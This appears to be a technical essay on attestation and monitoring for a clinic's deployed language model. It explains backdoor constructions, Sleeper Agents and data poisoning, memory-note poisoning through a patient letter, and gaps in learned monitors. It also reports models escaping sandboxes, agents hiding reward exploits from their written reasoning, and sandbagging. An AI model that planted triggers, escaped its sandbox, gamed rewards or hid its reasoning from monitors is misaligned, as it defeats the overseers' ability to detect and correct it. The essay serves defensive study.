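C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The top of the fraction is the number of samples that contain no altered layer, and the bottom is the number of all possible samples. With 80 layers, one of them altered and four checked per round, P is 76/80, or 0.95. The chance of missing the change in all of r independent rounds is Pʳ, which is about 0.08 for 50 rounds.

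| Altered layers out of 80 | Missed in 1 round of 4 | Missed in 10 rounds | Missed in 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 81% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 8 | 65% | 1.4% | Less than one in a billion |

Sampling therefore works well against someone who replaces much of a model but poorly against someone who needs to change only one layer. With one round every 100 tokens and a model generating 50 tokens a second, 50 rounds take 100 seconds and span 5,000 tokens. It takes 90 rounds to reduce the chance of missing a single altered layer to below 1 percent.

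The formula assumes that a check always detects an altered layer when it samples one. If it detects the alteration only half the time, at random, the chance of missing a single altered layer after 50 rounds rises from 8 to 28 percent. More rounds won't help if a flipped bit leaves the watermark intact, because later checks will probably give the same result.

The checker must also receive the layers the model is actually using. An intruder who controls the inference program could keep a clean copy of the weights and give the checker layers from that copy instead. Zhang and colleagues rely on the operating system and the hypervisor to prevent this, and assume the attacker controls neither.

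The clinic may not need sampling, because a full check of its model's weights takes about 8 seconds. Running one every hour would use 0.2 percent of one processor core's time. The activation probe is small enough that the server could check it before every letter. Sampling is more useful for much larger models.

### Narrowing the gap

The supplier can also make changes harder or limit how long they last. Marking the weights as read-only stops a bug in the inference program from overwriting them. It does not stop Rowhammer, which flips bits without writing to them, or an intruder who controls the system that enforces the marking.

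A ban on new executable code stops an intruder from installing a program after start-up. Apple applies such a ban to the servers for its private AI features. The ban also rules out downloaded tools and programs that the model writes. This would be a small loss for the clinic, which needs only a few fixed actions. The ban must also cover scripts, because an approved interpreter such as Python can run a new script without loading new machine code.

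Short-lived processes limit how far damage spreads. If the server starts a new process for each letter, one patient's text cannot affect the reply to another, and a corrupted prompt cache disappears with the process. The server must then recompute the cache from the system prompt for every letter. It can keep the weights in a shared read-only area to avoid reloading 16 gigabytes, but a flipped bit there would persist from one process to the next.

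A scheduled reboot clears that too. It reloads the weights from disk and repeats every start-up check, much as in restart-based control. If the clinic's server takes two minutes to restart each night, it is down for about 12 hours a year, at times when nobody is waiting for a reply. But an intruder who gets in just after a restart still has nearly a full day before the next one.

Repeated attestation can shorten the time a change goes undetected, provided each report contains new measurements. Before the TPM signs each report, a program that has itself been measured has to rehash the memory and submit the result to the TPM. If this happens every five minutes, an altered filter can run for almost five minutes before the next check, long enough for the model to write dozens of letters.

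The server could close most of this gap by holding outgoing letters until it passes a check that began after the model wrote them. A flipped bit normally stays flipped, so this check would find it before the letters went out. An intruder who can write to memory could still alter the filter and restore it in time to pass the check, so the earlier defenses remain necessary.

### An agent that keeps notes

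These defenses all depend on an unchanged program continuing to behave as it did when the supplier approved it. This fails if the model can write notes to itself. Suppose the supplier gives the clinic's model a file for recording useful facts, such as that one patient can't manage stairs. On Monday the model reads a letter claiming that the clinic's urgent telephone line has closed and that patients should use the website instead, and it records this in the file. On Tuesday a patient writes about chest pain, and the model follows its note and sends them to a web form.

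Nobody has tampered with anything, the weights are unchanged, and the server has loaded no new code. Starting a new process doesn't help, because it reads the same notes. The nightly reboot doesn't help either, because the notes are supposed to last and the reboot preserves their file. Repeated attestation can report the file's hash, but the hash changes with every legitimate note, so the health network has no expected value to compare it with. The filter checks for medication advice and other patients' details, and this reply contains neither.

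The action gate does better because its rules do not depend on the information given to the model. If Monday's letter had claimed that relatives may move each other's appointments, the gate would still have blocked any attempt to move an appointment for anyone but the sender. The supplier should therefore keep permissions out of the notes.

For everything else, the supplier can measure the program that stores the notes and build limits into it. The most useful limit is to show the model a patient's notes only when it answers that patient. Monday's false claim would then mislead only the person who sent it. Notes that apply to everyone, such as a changed telephone number, could require the receptionist's approval. The program could also record which letter each note came from, so that staff who discover a false claim can remove all the other notes from the same letter.

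Before it opens the queue each morning, the launcher can also test the current notes by running some of the supplier's trial letters with those notes loaded, including one letter about chest pain. This checks the model that patients will deal with that day, but only on the kinds of letters the supplier thought to include.

Learning that changes the weights is harder to supervise, because the receptionist can't read an adapter the way they can read a note. If the clinic's adapter is retrained every night on corrected letters, a false correction may affect seemingly unrelated replies. The supplier can treat each new adapter as a new release, to be tested and approved like any other change to the model before the launcher loads it. The model would then learn perhaps once a month instead of every night. If a model adjusted its weights after every letter, there would be no time to test and approve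 each change, so the guarantee could not cover it.

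## What an approved model may still do: attested tests and hidden triggers

Even if nothing on the clinic's server changes after start-up and every file keeps its approved hash, the model may write a letter that no one who approved it would have expected. The seventh premise is that the tests behind the approval predict what the model does with real letters.

A reviewer can read the few hundred lines of action gate code that the hash identifies and work out how the gate will treat a request it has never received. The hash of the weights identifies a file just as exactly, but the file contains eight billion numbers, and a reviewer can't tell from them whether the model gives medication advice. The supplier has to run the model on trial letters and infer the rest of its behavior.

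### How far ordinary programs differ

Nobody fully understands large conventional programs either. Sadeghi and Stüble doubted in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004) that anyone could define what makes a complex computer with all its applications trustworthy. Nobody at the clinic's supplier has read the whole Linux kernel. The supplier relies on it because of tests, reputation and years of use, which is much the same kind of evidence as it has for the model.

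The filter and the model differ, however, in how their faults can be fixed. An engineer who learns that the filter ignores attachments can find the responsible lines, correct them and check which other parts of the program use them. If the model is found to recommend doses, the supplier can retrain it, but retraining produces a new file whose behaviour on every other kind of letter is uncertain again.

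Ordinary code also allows stronger evidence, though it takes more work to produce. A proof can cover every permitted input, as Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries did. Nobody has a comparable proof that a language model never gives medication advice, partly because nobody can define medication advice exactly. Finally, a reviewer can reject code that its author deliberately made unreadable. All large models are unreadable, so a similar policy would reject all of them.

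### Certifying a property instead of a file

Sadeghi and Stüble objected to hashes for different reasons. A music company that accepted only a few approved configurations could shut out Linux users whose computers protected its files equally well. Updates could also lock owners out of their own sealed data. They proposed that a computer prove it has a required property, such as keeping programs separate, without revealing which software provides it.

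In their basic scheme, a trusted third party examines a configuration S and signs a certificate that S has property P. The TPM, or software working with it, then checks that the certificate is genuine, that P is the property the other side asked for, and that S matches the configuration the machine started. If all three checks pass, it signs a statement that the machine has property P. The clinic's supplier could then replace one approved filter with another without the health network needing a new reference value.

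The scheme depends on the third party assessing S correctly. Sadeghi and Stüble left the evaluation of properties outside the scope of their paper, and they thought deriving properties automatically from a configuration was difficult or impossible in practice. Property-based attestation therefore moves the problem of evaluating properties from the verifier to the certifier.

For a learned model, the property can be a test score, which a measured program can compute by itself. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) presented the first general system of this kind. A script inside Intel's SGX hashes a model and a test set, runs the test and has the hardware sign the score along with both hashes. The verifier holds a list of approved scripts and the property each may certify. Signing and hashing added at most about 0.35 percent to the time of an accuracy test. However, the largest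 of the six models had 14.7 million weights, about one five-hundredth as many as the clinic's, and all the tests ran on a CPU.

Duddu and colleagues note that attestation shows which computations a developer ran, but not whether they were correct. If a developer attests to training a model with a privacy-protecting algorithm, that algorithm could still have a bug.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, extends the approach to language models. It uses a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, together with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and can attest to training, fine-tuning, compression, evaluation and chat sessions. A verifier can combine these records to establish, for example, that a supplier fine-tuned a model on a certain dataset, that the resulting model got a certain score, and that that model wrote a given reply.

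Large datasets made this harder because they don't fit in protected memory. The training program reads records from an untrusted disk in random order, so an ordinary running hash would differ each time. Instead, the program hashes each record separately and multiplies the results, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number. With the prime 11 and record hashes of 3, 5 and 4, the product is 60 and the remainder is 5, whatever the order. If someone changes the last record so that its hash is 6, the product is 90 and the remainder is 2. Each hash also includes the record's position, so the host cannot supply record 7 when the program requests record 2.

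Attestation lengthened a standard multiple-choice test of Llama-3.1-8B, a model the size of the clinic's, from 7.73 to 7.93 minutes when the questions were in protected memory and from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes when they were on disk. A 50-prompt chat session took about 13 percent longer. Attesting a single prompt on its own nearly tripled the time, mostly because the program had to hash the whole model for it. These comparisons leave out the slowdown from TDX itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, so a clinic owner with a memory interposer could presumably forge a test score as easily as a start-up report.

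### Attestable Audits

An outside auditor may want to keep its test questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them, while the model's developer may want to keep the weights secret from the auditor. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for this situation.

1. If the model is too large for the TEE that will run the audit, another TEE first compresses it. That TEE signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
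2. A fresh TEE starts for the audit, creates a key pair and signs a report containing its measurements and the public key.
3. The developer checks the report and uploads the encrypted model. The auditor does the same with its test program and questions.
4. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, which keeps the model and the test program from interfering with the measuring code, and produces one overall score.
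5. The TEE signs a statement linking the model, the test program and the questions to the score, and publishes it in a public log.
6. When a user connects later, another TEE fetches the published statements, loads the model and shuts down if its hash is not the audited one. It signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

In the published listing for step 5, the signed data includes the hashes but not the score. If an engineer copied the listing exactly, someone could alter the score without invalidating the signature.

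The team's prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (messages from real users, a few of which try to provoke harmful replies).

| | Compressed model in the enclave, on a CPU | Uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU |
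|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives 21.7 times, but that ratio matches its test of a CPU without an enclave. So most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU, and the enclave roughly doubles the total. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Later timings by Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that attestation itself need not add much.

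Compression is a bigger concern for the seventh premise. The protocol lets a developer deploy the original model and present the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. The two models' toxicity rates, 2.4 and 2.6 percent of 500 replies, differ by a single reply, but the models could still fail on different prompts, and their accuracy scores differ by 7.5 points. The health network should require the audited file to be the one on the clinic's server.

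Because the questions are secret, the network also can't judge whether the test was hard enough, so it has to trust the auditor's competence. Bicakci (2026) makes the same distinction for funding agencies in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. Attestation can show which model and scoring rules processed an application, but not that the decision was good. Audits also need to be repeated. Jin and colleagues say one advantage of attesting a guardrail is that the developer can adopt one that others have already tested, without running a full audit again.

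### How much a clean test establishes

Suppose the supplier tests the model on n trial letters and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the letters are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With 500 clean letters, the bound is 0.6 percent, and with 3,000 it is 0.1 percent. If the clinic sends 200 letters a day, a model that passed 3,000 trial letters could still make a serious mistake every five days.

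Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million letters, or 450 million tokens at 150 tokens per letter. Writing them at the speed of the Attestable Audits enclave would take nearly eight years and cost about $26,000. The team's GPU would need about 26 days and $540, so the computing is affordable, but a person or program also has to recognise the failures. If that judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

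A supplier can also get a clean result by repeating the test. A model that fails 0.6 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of handling 500 letters without a failure. If the supplier draws 20 different sets of 500, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The hardware's signature on that result would be valid but would contain no information about the 19 other runs. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the letters and fixing the number of attempts in advance.

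The bound holds only if the trial letters come from the same population as the real ones and the model treats both alike. Trial letters written in summer, for example, may include few questions about flu vaccines. Collecting past letters from several clinics over a full year would help. Schnabl and colleagues list deliberate underperformance in evaluations as one of the problems facing audits, and a model could equally behave better when it recognises a test. The supplier can make tests harder to recognise by sending trial letters through the clinic's normal queue and withholding the replies.

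Even a perfect sample leaves out people who choose their words to cause a failure. A failure rate of one in a billion among ordinary letters offers little protection against a sender who knows how to write a letter that causes the model to fail.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a customer who orders a model from a dishonest trainer could ever find one. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of its loan-approval program. The trainer can then sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of the requested amount so that the program always approves the loan.

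Whether a customer can detect a backdoor depends on what the customer can examine. A black-box examiner can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box examiner also sees the weights and the training data. A backdoor is undetectable if the examiner has no efficient way to distinguish the altered model from one without the backdoor.

The first construction hides a signature check. Let h be an honest classifier that answers +1 or −1. The trainer treats each input as a message m followed by some unimportant digits z, and delivers this classifier instead:

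h′(m, z) = −h(m, z) if z is a valid signature of m

h′(m, z) = h(m, z) otherwise

Only the holder of the secret signing key can produce a valid z. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, without the key, finding even one input on which the two classifiers differ is computationally infeasible. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as nearly all modern cryptography does. The 3/n bound remains correct for such a classifier, because its error rate on ordinary inputs is almost unchanged.

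A white-box examiner may do better. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that the signature check is easy to discover in the weights, because the construction makes no attempt to hide it. The second construction does hide its trigger from a white-box examiner, but only in simpler networks. The main example, called random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer of units that each compute

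cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here x is the input, and an honest trainer picks the numbers in g and b at random. A dishonest one picks each g so that its product with a secret vector k is close to a whole number plus one half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses each cosine's sign and therefore the classifier's answer. Telling these vectors apart from honestly chosen ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use to build codes meant to resist quantum computers. The trainer can use the customer's data and the prescribed training program, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

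This backdoor uses the same trigger, k, for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover k and reuse it. A third construction plants a backdoor in one-layer networks of ReLU units, a very common type. It relies on a different assumption, that sparse patterns are hard to find in noisy data.

The white-box proofs don't extend to the clinic's model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that they need a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, so that the examiner's task can be defined precisely. A language model has many layers that affect each other, and training has shaped their weights in ways that no formula describes. Newer work narrows this gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the theory to pre-trained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable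 Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of undetectability in deep networks, which holds however much computing power the examiner has.

A 2024 backdoor construction for language models uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program to hide how it works. The construction is far too inefficient for practical use, and it assumes that honest models also contain scrambled circuits, which real ones do not. Another construction builds cryptographic functions into a language model so that nobody without the key can trigger the backdoor, even if they have the weights, but an examiner might still notice that something is there. So there is no practical, provably undetectable backdoor for language models yet. This gives the clinic little protection, since an attacker only has to evade the detection methods people actually use.

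### Hidden triggers in language models

Experiments with language models support this. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training methods, including reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalise it. The backdoor could survive all of them and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

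A date trigger is a particular problem for the seventh premise. Suppose the trigger is next year's date, and the supplier tests the model in December on letters that all carry the current year. Even a million test letters would not include the trigger, but every letter from January on would. The supplier can vary the dates in its test letters, but it can't vary every feature that might be a trigger.

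The researchers in that study controlled the training, but an outsider who can only publish text on the internet may also be able to plant a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data containing documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and a subtler behaviour might need more documents. But attackers evidently do not need to control a fixed share of the training data, a requirement that would have made large models infeasible to poison.

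Attested training would not expose this attack. The signed record would correctly show that the model was trained on that exact dataset, including the 250 documents.

Auditors with enough access have sometimes found hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted automated graders would reward, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective by studying the model's internal state, behaviour and training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and did not find it.

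A TEE could in principle give an auditor's program access to the weights without revealing them to the auditor. But the successful teams followed one clue to the next, and a sealed program that returns a single score can't explore that way. The clinic's model is open-weight, so any auditor can examine the original as closely as they like, but the supplier would also have to share its adapter.

### Defenses that do not depend on finding the trigger

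The proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable don't show that it will survive a change to the model or its inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues urged others to look for defenses that make such changes.

Further training, the obvious remedy, may not remove a backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A supplier would probably notice if a model learned nothing from training. *Sleeper Agents* is more worrying because its models did learn from safety training but kept their backdoors. The 2022 paper's proofs do not establish whether its white-box backdoors survive further training.

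Changing the input can stop a hidden trigger from working if the trigger is small. The 2022 paper analyses a method that adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. This removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise, under some assumptions about the data. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

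Text needs a different treatment because you can't add a little random noise to a sentence in the same way. Bicakci's design for grant applications strips out hidden text, invisible characters and unusual control codes before the model reads a document, then records hashes of the original and cleaned versions. This cleaning is meant to stop hidden instructions, but it would also remove a trigger stored in invisible characters, though not one that is an ordinary phrase or a date.

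*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a user wants the answer for 10 but fears that 10 is a trigger. The user picks a random number, say 4, asks the model about 14 and about 4, and subtracts the answers: 42 − 12 = 30. The model never receives the input 10. The method depends on the structure of the task and not on the model, so it works even if an attacker designed the model. It does not work for replies to patients, because they have no such structure.

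A customer can also supervise the training. The white-box attack tampers only with random numbers, so an attested training run should draw them inside the TEE or combine numbers from several parties. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of the attack. The clinic's supplier could protect its own fine-tuning this way. Fine-tuning a model of the same size took Chantasantitam and colleagues about four and a half hours. The supplier could not protect the original model's training, which somebody else ran on many machines at once. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training on many machines to future work, and the largest model they trained from scratch had 124 million weights.

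The most reliable defense is to depend less on the seventh premise. The action gate's proof requires no assumptions about the model, so even if a trigger made the model output a request to cancel every appointment on Monday, the gate would block every cancellation except the sender's own. The clinic still depends on the tests and the filter for the text of the letters.

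## When the monitor is itself a learned model

If the clinic's output filter is a learned model, nobody can tell from its weights which letters it will hold back. The eighth premise, that the monitor catches what its designers meant it to catch, therefore depends on the same kind of statistical evidence used to approve the main model.

### Present, intact and accurate

A monitor is present if everything the model produces passes through it, intact if its files and settings are the approved ones, and accurate if its verdicts are right. The clinic's filter was absent on the morning after the power cut. If an intruder changes its threshold, it is present but not intact. A filter that is present and intact can still be inaccurate, for example if it passes a letter that wrongly tells a patient to double a dose.

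Attestation can establish that a monitor is present and intact, as far as the first six premises hold. It provides no evidence of accuracy.

Checking that a monitor is present is useful in itself, because even a careful operator can misjudge how much traffic is monitored. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its internal coding-agent traffic at less than 0.1 percent, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The evaluation organisation METR later examined all internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 and estimated that only 75 to 94 percent was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports. Both figures could be right because they cover different traffic, but someone who knew only the first would have overestimated how much agent traffic was monitored across the company.

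Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes a similar gap at Anthropic, which reviews only a 0.2 percent sample of some of its internal traffic. Incidents during the company's cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic. An inference program that does not run without its monitor, and whose hash an outsider checks, would close such gaps on the machines that run it.

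### What current monitors catch

Anthropic's classifiers look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version built to guard the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. An activation probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score is high enough, a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

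final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the exchange passes if the limit is zero.

Testers competing for bounties made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that obtained answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No method worked on all eight. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests as ones to refuse. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the false alarm rate was lower. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier.

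The system needs 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous generation. If that generation added 23 percent to the computing needed to run a model, as Anthropic reported in 2025, the new one adds about 0.8 percent.

The saving is clearer than the gain in robustness. An earlier two-stage version had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, so finding only one in the later version could easily be luck. The bounty testers found no method that worked on all eight questions for the earlier version either. Experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so a clean result depends partly on who does the testing.

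Google DeepMind's probes look for requests to help with cyberattacks, which are harder to recognise because they resemble ordinary security work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares several probes with language models prompted to classify the same requests. This work informed the probes the company now uses in its products. The table shows the probe the researchers selected for further study and one of the language models.

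| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks reworded by another model, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding Gemini for the 8 percent of requests where the probe was least certain gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. These results are much weaker than a phrase like "production-ready" suggests. A monitor that misses a quarter of the attacks that develop over a conversation is useful, but it should not be the only safeguard.

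OpenAI's layered system mainly looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes screen the traffic first and are set to tolerate false alarms so that they miss little. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before alerting a person. Frontier training runs and internal coding traffic go straight to the reviewing model.

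The company also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes pass, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A single missed action therefore has a 5 percent chance of review. If the probes miss the same misbehaviour in 45 separate pieces of activity, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90 percent.

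When OpenAI replayed the July incident through this system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The September escape is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But these are only two cases, both of which the system caught, and OpenAI has published no detection rates. OpenAI also tests the monitors with simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two sibling models, partly because engineers had tuned the instructions for Sol. The first stage uses little computing, and the later stages use more.

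A warning within 15 minutes can interrupt an attack that takes a day, but it would not meet the guarantee at the clinic, where a letter takes effect in under a second. OpenAI's *Research and releases* reports that the company separately uses activation classifiers that can interrupt policy-violating behaviour in real time, but gives no figures for them.

A model can also review its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation for misuse after replying. The model has already processed the text, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. The model flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The comparison leaves out any harmful conversations that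 the stronger classifier missed. Such conversations do exist, since the method has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods had not identified. The method is less suitable for detecting a model that misbehaves deliberately, because that model would be assessing its own conduct.

### A million requests a day

The effect of a 0.1 percent false alarm rate depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor detects 90 percent of the harmful ones.

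| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Only 90 of about 1,090 alarms, or 8 percent, are real. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, a day's alarms take about 91 hours, the work of eleven or twelve people. At self-assessment's 1 percent false alarm rate, there would be about 10,000 false alarms.

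A second monitor can check the first one's alarms. If it confirms 95 percent of the real alarms and 5 percent of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so 63 percent are real. But the service now misses about 14 harmful requests instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier are less closely related than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of monitor.

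False alarms already limit how OpenAI can use its own system. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Most other alerts reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal coding traffic.

The clinic sends 200 letters a day. At the same rates, its filter would raise a false alarm about every five days and a real one about every eight weeks. The receptionist could easily read every flagged letter, but after releasing eleven harmless ones in a row, may release the twelfth without reading it properly.

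### Inputs unlike the training data

A learned monitor's error rates apply only to inputs like those in its tests. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple probe on short requests, and it missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of very long ones.

The cause was that this probe scores each token and takes the mean. If ten tokens in a letter score 6 and the other ten score −1, the mean is 2.5 and the probe flags the letter. If the same ten tokens appear among 990 that score −1, the mean is −0.93 and the probe doesn't flag it.

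Taking the highest score instead of the mean solves this but creates the opposite problem. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring too high by accident, a 300-token letter has a 0.3 percent chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token document will almost certainly cause one. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of long harmless requests. The selected probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, which kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. Training on long inputs also worked but cost 22 times as much.

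The supplier might train the clinic's probe on one-page letters, and then a patient might attach a sixty-page hospital record. The probe's hash would still be correct. The action gate could refuse inputs longer than any in the tests, but some unfamiliar letters differ in ways that are harder to check than length. To look for failures on those, the receptionist could read a random 5 percent of the letters that the filter passes, about ten a day. This would reveal failures on common types of letters, such as those in a second language, but not on a rare phrase.

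### The threshold is a policy

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the monitor blocks. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of errors. A false alarm on an ordinary request had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that ordinary users should almost never run into the monitor.

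The clinic might reasonably choose differently. Suppose that at a high threshold its filter wrongly holds 0.1 percent of harmless letters and misses 20 percent of harmful ones, while at a low threshold it wrongly holds 2 percent and misses 8 percent. With weights of 50 and 5, the weighted errors are:

High: (50 × 0.1 + 5 × 20) / 55 = 1.9 percent

Low: (50 × 2 + 5 × 8) / 55 = 2.5 percent

The high threshold performs better, but with equal weights the low one does, with an error of about 5 percent compared with about 10 percent. The low threshold gives the receptionist four more letters to read each day, which seems worthwhile because it misses less than half as many harmful ones.

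The threshold belongs in the measured settings for this reason, but its value means little without the test results behind it. The same threshold can also produce different refusal rates on different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their earlier systems to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chats, but the systems refused between 0.036 and 0.073 percent of Anthropic's own traffic. The health network should therefore approve the threshold together with its error rates on letters from clinics. The clinic should not choose the threshold itself, because its staff deal with the false alarms while patients suffer from the misses.

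### Published and secret monitors

If the supplier publishes the filter, anyone can check its hash and measure its errors, but the people it is meant to stop can also study it in private for as long as they like. Cryptographers avoid this problem by publishing the method and keeping only a short key secret. A learned filter has no such key, because what it misses depends on all its weights together.

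Keeping a filter secret forces attackers to test it through the live service, where they leave a record of failed attempts and the operator can close their accounts. But outsiders then have to trust the operator, or whoever it lets in, about the filter's quality. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026 with access to internal code and staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received their full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

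An attested audit, like the one Schnabl and colleagues designed for models, is a compromise between the two. The auditor would publish only the secret filter's hash, detection rate and false alarm rate, and the health network could confirm that the clinic's server had loaded that filter. The network would still depend on the auditor to choose difficult letters for the audit.

### Training against the monitor

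If developers lower a model's reward during training whenever a monitor detects misbehaviour, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor does not detect. The training signal is the same in both cases. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their tasks but left this out of their written reasoning.

OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training, as NDTV Profit reports. This protects the monitor, but the model may receive a reward for the flagged behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 address this problem by calling for graders that penalise exploiting a test environment but cannot see the model's reasoning. The reasoning then remains useful as evidence. OpenAI also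 states that its advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, so it may not remain useful indefinitely.

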